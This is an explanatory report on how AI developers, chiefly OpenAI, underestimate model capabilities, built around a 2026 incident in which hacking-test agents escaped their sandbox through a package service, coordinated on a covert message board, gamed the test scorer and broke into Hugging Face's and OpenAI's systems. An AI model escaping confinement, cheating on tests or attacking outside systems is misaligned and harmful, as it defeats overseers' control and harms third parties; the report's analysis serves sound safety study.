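# How AI developers have underestimated their own models, and how forecasts and evaluations are revised after incidents

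## What does it mean for a developer to underestimate a model?

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, estimate what each new model can do before they decide how tightly to confine it during testing, which protections to add and who may use it. These estimates rest partly on tests and partly on judgement. If an estimate is too low, the protections based on it may be too weak. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running as agents, which carry out long tasks step by step with software tools. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote afterwards in *The Defender's Window* that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. "Underestimated" can describe several different mistakes, and telling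 them apart requires a few terms.

### The terms

A model's *capability* is what it can do when someone uses it well, whether or not it normally does it. Its *propensity* is how likely it is to do something it can do, in given conditions. A woman who speaks fluent Portuguese but never uses it at work has the capability to speak it, but a low propensity to do so there.

A more capable model can be less likely to overstep its task. OpenAI found its newer model Astra much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI also designed tests that gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried that in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

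A *capability evaluation* is a test meant to measure what a model can do, often with some of its safeguards off. *Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability, through prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. A test with weak elicitation can underestimate a model, just as an eye test without corrective lenses can underestimate how well a patient is able to see. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test showed a model can do and what better elicitation shows the same model can do.

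A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, named in a developer's safety policy, at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, compared the policies of twelve developers, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists thresholds first among the features they share. A *capability forecast* is a dated or conditional prediction of what a future model will be able to do, for example that a model will reach a threshold by a certain date if progress continues at the present rate. A developer keeps a *safety margin* when it strengthens safeguards before a model reaches the threshold, in case its measurements are off.

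### From a test score to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, is the policy that matters most for the events of 2026. It starts from a threat model, which describes how an ability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework sets thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research.

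Before releasing a model covered by the policy, OpenAI runs automated tests that it calls Scalable Evaluations. Testers can't try a model on a real power grid, so they use exercises that require similar skills and set in advance the score at which a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI says it aims to test the model as a determined attacker would have it, at its highest settings, in a variant that almost never refuses, and with the best available scaffold (the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions). If the company plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone could then modify), the testers should also try training it further.

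The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards. It can ask for what OpenAI calls Deep Dives, such as attack exercises by human experts, laboratory studies or assessments by outside organisations. If the scores stayed below the marks, it can also conclude that the model falls short of the threshold and recommend nothing further. An underestimate can go unnoticed at this last point, since a low score may end the inquiry unless somebody has another reason to distrust it. OpenAI partly guards against this by treating any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and by asking the group to judge all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

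OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, adds that some evaluations can help to rule out a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that the model has reached it. For example, if every model above a threshold must be able to do a certain basic exercise, a model that can't do it is below the threshold, but one that can may still be below it too. A model might also fail because the testers gave it too little time or poor tools, so any finding that a threshold has been ruled out depends on the quality of the elicitation.

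Once a model has crossed a threshold, the Advisory Group judges whether the planned safeguards reduce the risk enough, taking into account the risk that other companies' models already pose. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects, overseen by a board committee. A measurement therefore goes through at least two rounds of human judgement before it has any effect, and the people who make the final decision also run the business.

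### The High and Critical thresholds for hacking

OpenAI has two levels in cybersecurity, and both depend on exploits, which are working methods of taking advantage of a software flaw. The upper level depends on zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Level | Wording in brief | What OpenAI committed itself to |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by carrying out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" automatically, or by finding flaws of practical use to an attacker and turning them into exploits automatically | Tighter security; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
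| Critical | With tools but without human help, the model can develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems"; or it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal" | Safeguards during development too, whatever the release plans; a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would suffice |

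The wording is open to interpretation, including how hardened a "reasonably hardened" target must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, calls the High threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high", and adds that models might give human attackers an enormous boost well before they automate anything. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) words the High threshold differently. It covers models that can develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or that "meaningfully assist" with complex and stealthy intrusions, and assisting is a lower bar than automating. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about whether the same test results put a model at High.

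The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (2026), is a voluntary framework built around a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a series of Risk Reports, with provisions for publishing the reports and for outside review. Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels, tests models for early signs that they are nearing one, and prepares countermeasures in advance. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also introduced Tracked Capability Levels in some areas.

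### Four ways to be wrong

A developer can underestimate a model when its tests fail to bring out something the model can do. Suppose the testers allow a model fifty steps for each hacking exercise and it solves a third of them. A month later, an outsider allows the same model five hundred steps and it solves most of them. The developer's estimate was therefore wrong from the start.

A developer can underestimate its next model by forecasting too low, even if its tests of the current model are sound. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. That November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%. Anyone who had measured GPT-5 correctly but planned for a modest gain would have been badly wrong three months later. OpenAI concluded that it should plan as though each new model could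 reach High capability in cybersecurity.

A developer can underrate a model's *effect* by measuring its ability correctly but misjudging what it can do outside the test. A model may earn an accurate, middling score on test exercises and still get far into a real company's network, because real networks contain forgotten permissions and old bugs that the exercises leave out. Brockman describes the Hugging Face break-in partly in these terms, saying the agents combined previously unknown flaws with login details that had already leaked onto the internet. Rerunning the original test would not reveal the problem, because the score would be the same. The error is in the threat model or in where the developer set the threshold.

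A developer misjudges a model's propensity when it knows that the model can do something but wrongly expects it to do so only when asked. OpenAI defines both of its hacking thresholds by what a model *can* do, so every capability score can be right and the developer can still make this mistake. Propensity appears elsewhere in OpenAI's policy, for instance in the safeguards against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions. The policy also defines sandbagging as the "ability and propensity" to respond to a test in a way that differs significantly from performance under real conditions. If a model does worse in tests because it is sandbagging, its developer can miss an ability by misjudging a propensity, so one incident may belong to several categories.

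A developer can often tell these errors apart after the fact. If the old model does the surprising thing when retested with better tools and more time, the original test missed an ability. If its score stays the same, the developer has to check the target and the instructions to see whether the model succeeded because the defences were weaker than the exercise had assumed, or whether it did something nobody had asked for. If the developer recorded a dated prediction, comparing it with the result shows whether the forecast was too low.

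The four kinds of mistake also have different remedies. Better elicitation fixes the first but not the last, which calls for monitoring, confinement and changes in training. Poor security is not one of the four, because a company can rate its model correctly and still leave a test environment connected to the internet. When the company apologises for that, it is admitting an engineering mistake, not necessarily that it underestimated the model.

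### "Cannot rule out" is a different statement

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. The announcement was not an admission of error, though it may have looked like another one so soon after the Hugging Face incident. Such an admission requires an earlier estimate that later evidence contradicts, and OpenAI withdrew no earlier estimate in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It repeated that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High. It also reported that the evidence so far did not settle whether Astra had Critical capability, and it applied stricter controls in the meantime.

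In a *precautionary determination*, a developer treats a model as having reached a threshold because it cannot show that the model hasn't. OpenAI describes doing so "even in the absence of direct evidence" that a model has reached the threshold. This shifts the burden of proof, since uncertainty would ordinarily leave a model below the threshold.

The phrase gives no probability, which limits what an outsider can learn from it. A company could use it when it thinks there is only a remote chance that the model meets the threshold, or when it is nearly sure that it does. Whether a company uses the phrase also depends on how good its tests are, since a company with no tests could rule out nothing. OpenAI's precaution looked well judged when the company concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, but the opposite finding would not have made it a mistake.

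A developer can take a sound precaution and still forecast poorly. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the announcement about Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described a revision as future work. Whatever happened in the following two weeks, OpenAI had very little of the lead time that its 2025 statement implied.

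### What each kind of error costs

If a developer rates a model too low, it adds safeguards late or not at all. Under OpenAI's policy, a model at High needs protections against misuse before outsiders can use it, and a model at Critical needs them while it is still in training. A company that mistakes Critical for High will therefore train the model under rules that are too weak. The mistake may also harm others who had no part in the decision, as it did Hugging Face.

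Overestimating a model also has drawbacks. OpenAI said its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused part of its training for two weeks, and it estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. These burdens stemmed from both the Hugging Face incident and the suspicion about Astra, and OpenAI did not separate them, so they are at best a rough guide to the burden of precaution alone. OpenAI also warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop users' legitimate work, including network defense. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, OpenAI acknowledged that its newer requirements slow releases.

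Erring towards caution seems easy to justify when it means risking a few weeks' delay to avoid thousands of deaths. It is harder to justify in cybersecurity, because the same skills serve attack and defence. According to Brockman, models that anyone can download are only a few months behind the frontier in hacking ability. If he is right, a developer that overrates its model and withholds it from security teams deprives them of a tool that attackers will have within months anyway. Developers therefore have to decide how cautious to be, and a safety margin is meant to set that amount. OpenAI commits itself to "appropriate safety margins" in deciding what risk to accept, but gives no figure for them.

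## What did OpenAI's leaders say after the Hugging Face incident?

On 16 August 2026 Greg Brockman wrote on his personal blog that the break-in at Hugging Face showed OpenAI had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. The post is undated, but iXBT, a Russian technology site, gives the date as 16 August in *OpenAI призналась* (2026) ("OpenAI has admitted"), and The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* places it on a Sunday, the day before he appeared on CNBC.

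In the next sentence Brockman promised that OpenAI was strengthening its safety requirements "accordingly". He did not say which requirements, for which models or by when, so a reader in August could not have checked whether OpenAI was keeping the promise. He then listed four ways OpenAI protects itself. Its models check new code, sort security alerts and search its systems for ways an attacker could get in, and the company is investing in basic controls, such as limiting who has access to what. These measures defend OpenAI against attackers but do not change how it estimates what a model can do.

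Brockman was just as brief about the mistake. He didn't name a model, a test score or an earlier prediction, so readers had to work out which estimate he was correcting.

### The estimate he was correcting

One candidate is OpenAI's forecast of December 2025. Its models' capture-the-flag scores had jumped from 27% to 76%, and OpenAI planned as though each new model could reach the High level. The forecast was right about the level, since OpenAI later rated GPT-5.6 Sol at High. OpenAI's December post also defined High to include attacks on well-defended systems, which covers much of what happened in July.

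OpenAI's December plan dealt mainly with people misusing its models. The main safeguards were to train models to refuse harmful requests, monitor users for abuse, have outside experts try to get past the protections, and offer the strongest abilities only to approved defenders. OpenAI also mentioned controls on outgoing network traffic, but it did not discuss the possibility that a model might attack another company during a test without anyone asking it to.

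Brockman probably did not mean that OpenAI was wrong to rate GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical, because OpenAI repeated that rating on 7 August, nine days before his post. In any case, a different model did most of the work in the break-in. OpenAI says it trained this internal research model, which is similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release it. Under OpenAI's policy, a High model needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour only before large-scale internal use, and the company says that only a small number of its staff used this one.

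OpenAI also had to judge what its agents could break out of when it designed their test environment, though it never published this estimate as a score or a level. It cut the agents off from the open internet but let them fetch software packages through a service it hosted. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that these controls balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". That understanding was too optimistic, because the agents reached the internet through the package service.

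OpenAI's first public account (OpenAI, 2026), published on 21 July, supports this reading. It cited tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which models such as GPT-5.6 Sol sustained long, multi-step attacks, and concluded that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". So the tests had already shown much of the models' skill, and the surprise was how well it worked on real companies' systems. Brockman's phrase "real-world" is consistent with that, although he did not say there whether better tests could have revealed the danger in advance.

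### From the first signals to the disclosure

The break-in began with a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that got stuck started looking for the answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face.

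The models had learned some of their methods earlier, during training. The dates come from the technical report and a shorter account that OpenAI published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another in the package service from 12 May, and used the service to reach the internet by 26 May | Around the end of the month, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and some forbidden internet access |
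| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package service | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | An alert on 5 July led responders to the takeover. They rebuilt the service and withdrew the agents' credentials, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
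| 8–10 July | Regained internet access, set up a new message board and found leaked login details for Hugging Face accounts | The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on these tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
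| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure | An alert on 19 July started an investigation. OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it on 21 July |

One team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, and the responders to the June alert had identified it too. Yet OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know on 5 July that the board existed or why it mattered. The responders closed the holes they knew of and rebuilt the service, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, four days after it discovered the takeover and two days before the break-in began. The public version had protections that the version under test lacked.

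At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. OpenAI learned of its part in this while investigating a different attack. The alert of 19 July concerned agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

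OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That is true of the activity on OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its own systems, and announced it three days before OpenAI's alert. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had been told. OpenAI's published dates are consistent with this.

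The company conceded part of this on 26 August. "With the benefit of hindsight", it wrote in the technical report, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The shorter account, published the same day, used "should" instead of "could". *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) went further than either version, since a quicker response might still have failed to stop the breach. OpenAI does claim, based on its own reconstruction, that the monitoring it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened, so the claim is weaker evidence of how they would handle a new kind of attack.

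Some staff may have seen trouble coming before any of these alerts. The *Financial Times* spoke to more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter, according to OODA Loop's summary, *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race*. Testing and security staff were "unsurprised" but "freaked out". Some of these people said OpenAI had received warnings that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident, after earlier tests showed that models could escape and attempt real damage. The sources are anonymous, and the summary does not say who gave the warnings, when, or to whom. If they are right, "we underestimated" describes the estimate that guided the company's decisions, but some employees' estimates were higher.

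Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, had foreseen the agents' behaviour. In a public talk on 1 July about confining agents, which The Stack reported after the incident, he said that models "might try to help you in an overzealous fashion" and try to take full control of the machine they run on. He argued for giving each agent its own small virtual machine, which makes escape harder. OpenAI made that design compulsory for the affected research systems on 20 July, which suggests that some of them had been running without it. A better virtual machine alone would not have closed the route the agents took, because OpenAI deliberately let them use the package service.

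### What the other statements admit

Brockman first tried to explain the incident to journalists in New York on 23 July. He suggested that models had become so capable in so many fields that it was hard to keep track of how good they were in any one of them, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. He did not say that any estimate had been too low. His explanation fits this incident poorly, because cybersecurity is one of the three areas in which OpenAI's policy sets thresholds, and the agents escaped during a test of that skill. Brockman also promised a full investigation and said that OpenAI was looking at "every single piece of our pipeline", as Gold (2026), in *What went wrong*, reported for CNN.

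On 17 August, the day after his post, Brockman told CNBC that the incident was a window into future automated attacks and that attackers would have similar abilities within months. He also warned that human-written code is full of small flaws that AI can combine, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Says Hugging Face Incident Was A Window Into Automated Attacks*. Both statements concern capability, but neither corrects an earlier judgement by OpenAI. The first forecasts how other people will use AI, and the second describes weaknesses in the targets.

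In its accounts of 26 August, OpenAI wrote at length about the models' behaviour, which it said "fell well short of where we want to be". It named four patterns behind this behaviour: the agents cheated on their tests, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals.

Earlier in July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed a description of the company's latest model as a rottweiler that would grab a problem by the throat and not let go until it was done, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by OODA Loop. OpenAI's investigators later found that its agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and that the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the limits of their confinement. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.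 Altman's remark was about how the model tends to behave, and even a perfect measurement of the models' hacking skill would not have shown what they would do when they were stuck.

OpenAI was more direct about security and response, writing, "This incident should never have occurred." It acknowledged that it had not extended the protections on its public products to all internal tests and had been weak at escalating early warnings. These would have been faults even if it had rated every model correctly.

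A passage on capability in the technical report also comes close to Brockman's admission. OpenAI wrote that organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, or that attackers are limited by human attention. It addressed this to organisations in general and did not say there that it had made the same assumptions when it designed its own test environment.

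In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on 7 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the need to build defensive systems must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes (Willison, 2026). This could be a criticism of OpenAI or of its competitors. Pachocki did not say in the passage that OpenAI had been reckless or mention a mistaken estimate.

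### Is the admission also an advertisement?

Brockman's post was partly a sales pitch. His ten recommendations included giving security teams an AI agent, with OpenAI's Codex named first, and seeking approval to use GPT-Daybreak-Blue, an OpenAI model for vetted defenders. He said ChatGPT had found 13 security problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes and fixed them within an hour. Six days earlier, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security work, and new tiers of access for approved defenders (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation The Next Web gave as $852 billion. Its admission that its models hack better than it expected also advertises them to companies buying security software.

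Some observers suspected that OpenAI had staged the incident to show off its models. Forlini found no evidence of that and noted reports that OpenAI's own safety teams were alarmed. The timing also makes staging less likely, because Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it five days before OpenAI said anything. Hugging Face then said that it had to defend itself with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, because an American model's strict safeguards made it useless for the job. OpenAI would be unlikely to arrange that to advertise its cyber products. It would also have had to deceive CrowdStrike, the security company that advised on the investigation, and METR and Redwood Research, which independently examined the models' behaviour.

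The milder complaint, that Brockman chose the most flattering thing to admit, is harder to dismiss. He could have written that OpenAI let a test continue after an alert, or that it failed to connect two teams' observations. Either admission would have embarrassed the company without making its products sound better. Instead he wrote, "We underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models," which is embarrassing but also makes the products sound better. The post does not mention the missed alerts.

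OpenAI published those less flattering facts ten days later, with dates. Brockman also told readers that there were "plenty of competitors" to consider and that acting quickly mattered more than the specific tool. Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face all signed the open letter in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which urges a surge in defensive work. Their support is some evidence that the threat is real, since Anthropic and Google compete with OpenAI and Hugging Face was the victim of its models. Many of the other signatories sell security products, though, so the group is not disinterested.

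Axios reported that in the last week of August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the incident, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. A written admission by the company's president that it misjudged its models could help someone argue that its precautions were inadequate. That legal risk is a reason to believe the admission, since people rarely volunteer statements that can be used against them.

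But admitting that it "underestimated" a danger may also be relatively safe for a company, because it can then say that it did not knowingly accept the risk. The late-May sighting and the June alert already weaken that defence. The warnings that the *Financial Times* reported would weaken it much further if documents confirmed them, because OpenAI would have had a more accurate estimate from its own staff before the break-in and gone ahead without acting on it.

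## Was the ability itself underestimated, or what the model would do with it?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the abilities of OpenAI's models should not have surprised anyone. It published this on 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in and more than three weeks before Brockman wrote that OpenAI had underestimated its models. If Epoch was right, OpenAI's main mistake was not its estimate of what the models could do.

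### Epoch's case

Epoch noted that the attack required the models to find at least three unknown security flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, turn them into exploits and combine them to gain more and more access. It pointed to five tests that together had shown models doing all of this before July. It concluded that the best models could carry out this kind of attack with their safeguards switched off, although the details would have been hard to predict. Epoch considered it a separate and very important matter that the models had attacked a company merely to cheat on a test.

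The results below come from that post and from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are Anthropic models. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills, built the last two tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Evidence before the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Build an exploit for a flaw described to it, in 898 tasks based on real software | Mythos Preview made a large jump |
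| ExploitBench | Build exploits for 41 known flaws in a web browser's code, with credit for partial progress | Mythos built one that worked more reliably than the best human attempts |
| AISI's cyber ranges | Take over a simulated company network from start to finish | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so consistently, in attacks that would take human experts several working days |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a whole attack | Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% |
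| FrontierCyber | Solve hard challenges that involve real targets | GPT-5.6 Sol found several unknown flaws, some of them in widely used software |

This evidence is strongest on exploiting flaws that someone has already described to the model. It is weaker on finding flaws, which the break-in also required. In June, Epoch found no benchmark that still separated the best models by their ability to spot flaws in source code. It looked instead at 21 organisations, whose reports of serious flaws in May were 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this kind of work, so heavier spending may explain much of the rise. The FrontierCyber result is better evidence because GPT-5.6 Sol found previously unknown flaws during a test.

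Epoch's evidence also concerned Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, not the internal research model behind most of the break-in. This probably matters little, since that model and GPT-5.6 Sol are similar in scale. According to OpenAI's technical report, one GPT-5.6 agent did run its own commands on a Hugging Face server, but it used a method that another agent had developed.

Epoch mentioned an earlier case that bears on behaviour as well as skill. Staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had accidentally given a model an impossible hacking challenge, and it tried to get into the evaluation system itself. OpenAI could therefore have known before the break-in that a stuck model might attack the test instead of the target.

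### The Cyber Capabilities Index

To compare models over time, Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a Cyber Capabilities Index. It adapted the method of its general index, which Epoch AI describes as a way to compare models even after they reach the top score on individual benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that gives the score it expects from a model at each level of ability. In its simplest form, such a curve is

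score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

where C is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a sets how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Since C belongs to the model and not to any one benchmark, a model's results on several benchmarks yield one estimate of its ability.

In June, Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. In a July post, Epoch added GPT-5.6 Sol to the chart and described it and Mythos as "very large leaps" over the earlier trend.

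AISI had seen a similar change in its own tests. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. A forecast that extended the 2025 trend would have been too low by the spring. By July, however, test results for GPT-5.6 Sol were available, so OpenAI did not need a forecast to know that its models were unusually good at hacking.

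The index has weaknesses as a guide to real attacks. Epoch took many of the scores from developers' own reports, and the tests differ in how many attempts they allow. Most also measure how well models build exploits in simplified exercises. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals*, a 2025 paper on real-world penetration testing, warned that such benchmarks leave out significant complexities of companies' live systems. It added that nobody had yet comprehensively evaluated capable agents on such systems.

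### One agent and many

The benchmarks in Epoch's index mostly score one attempt at a time. ExploitGym's score, for example, is the average success rate of a single attempt across all its tasks. OpenAI gives its models 12 or 16 tries on some of its hacking tests, but each try is separate. In the break-in, about 700 agents shared what they found.

A simplified example shows how much sharing can matter. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an agent working alone has a 5% chance of completing each. It will complete the attack about once in 8,000 tries. If a thousand agents try separately, the chance that at least one completes it is about 12%. If they share each completed step so the others can build on it, success is almost certain, because only one of the thousand needs to complete each step. A test of single agents would give the same very low score in all three cases. The gain would be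 smaller in practice, since copies of one model tend to fail in the same places.

Researchers were already comparing single agents with teams before the incident. In *COHORT* (2026), agents had to defend simulated networks against attacks. A single agent produced a working defence 10.7% of the time, a team with specialised roles 38.6%, and a team that also included a critic 46.7%. But the full team cost about five times as much per attempt as the single agent. Five independent attempts by a single agent would have produced at least one working defence about 43% of the time, so most of the team's advantage may have come from spending more.

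Other studies suggest the same. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026) cites research in which a strong single agent matched many teams of similar agents, and some of the teams' gains disappeared when both had the same reasoning budget. That research covered general reasoning, coding and agent tasks, not hacking. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) did test hacking, comparing a lone attacker with parallel agents that could not communicate and with a team that had a shared channel. It used the team in later experiments because the team could coordinate attacks across different parts of a network.

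These studies show that a single agent's score may not predict what a group can do, though none of them involved hundreds of agents that found one another without permission. OpenAI could have anticipated some of this, because it had trained its internal model to work with other agents and gives its models an official tool for it.

### The defences that failed

The agents also got past defences that OpenAI had trusted. In its technical report, OpenAI attributed this to unexpected coordination between agents, unknown flaws in supporting software and indirect routes through the network. It wrote that it needed stronger controls "in light of the capabilities exhibited by the models involved", which suggests it had underestimated the models' ability.

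But a defence can also fail because it was weaker than its owner thought. Tests had already shown that GPT-5.6 Sol could find unknown flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI's package service was software that agents could reach. OpenAI also knew by 5 July that agents had taken control of the service, so it didn't need a better hacking test to learn that the service was vulnerable.

Daniel Alabi, an electrical and computer engineering professor at the University of Illinois, offered another explanation in Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*. He said OpenAI had relied on a fixed assessment of the model's intent at the start of the test, even though a long-running agent can gain new abilities as it works. An agent that has found a password can do things it could not do before, although the model has not changed. Alabi said each change in an agent's abilities should prompt a new assessment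 of what it can do and whether it should continue. He spoke a month before OpenAI published its technical report, so he could not have known how much the agents had gained from one another.

### What OpenAI found about the agents' behaviour

OpenAI's own analysis focused on the conditions under which agents misbehaved. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses flaws from ordinary programs, a web browser's code and the Linux operating system, and isn't limited to flaws known to be exploitable. Since the 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 93% of those discussed on the agents' message board, an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

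Agents were also more likely to take part in the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Some had far larger reasoning budgets than customers can buy, because OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do. An agent that works for longer has more chances to come across the board, so this does not show that extra reasoning made the agents more willing to break rules. But good elicitation did increase the risk, because the large budgets OpenAI needed to avoid underestimating its models also gave stuck agents more time to look for a way out.

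After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task while it works on ExploitGym. With the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in either ChatGPT or Codex, its coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the original. This is some of the clearest evidence that the model's propensity to make such attacks was at issue, since OpenAI changed the conditions and not the model.

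The figures are preliminary, and OpenAI designed the test after it knew what to look for. A hundredfold drop would also leave considerable risk. If it applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain, and one agent was enough to post working Hugging Face credentials for all the others.

OpenAI also reviewed past training and found that attempts to probe forbidden systems had become more common during one run that contributed to the internal model. The model had sometimes earned a reward for them. For example, one task asked an agent to set the time on a social media post. The interface had no way to do this, so the agent took control of the machine to change the time. OpenAI had records of this behaviour before July but identified the trend only afterwards.

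### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI brought in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the models' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from the main board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

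The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% ran on the internal model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had meant to keep them all apart. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was running. Agents agreed on ways to pause or veto one another's work, and some later used cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. Several ran experiments to get information for the group, even though doing so was likely to make them fail their own tasks.

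The agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had written that the agents were looking for solutions online, and the investigators found evidence of that too. The investigators had AI tools examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60%, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

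Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. The investigators found one that refused to take part and another that limited what it did, but over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board soon joined in. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw, so misunderstanding them does not easily explain this behaviour.

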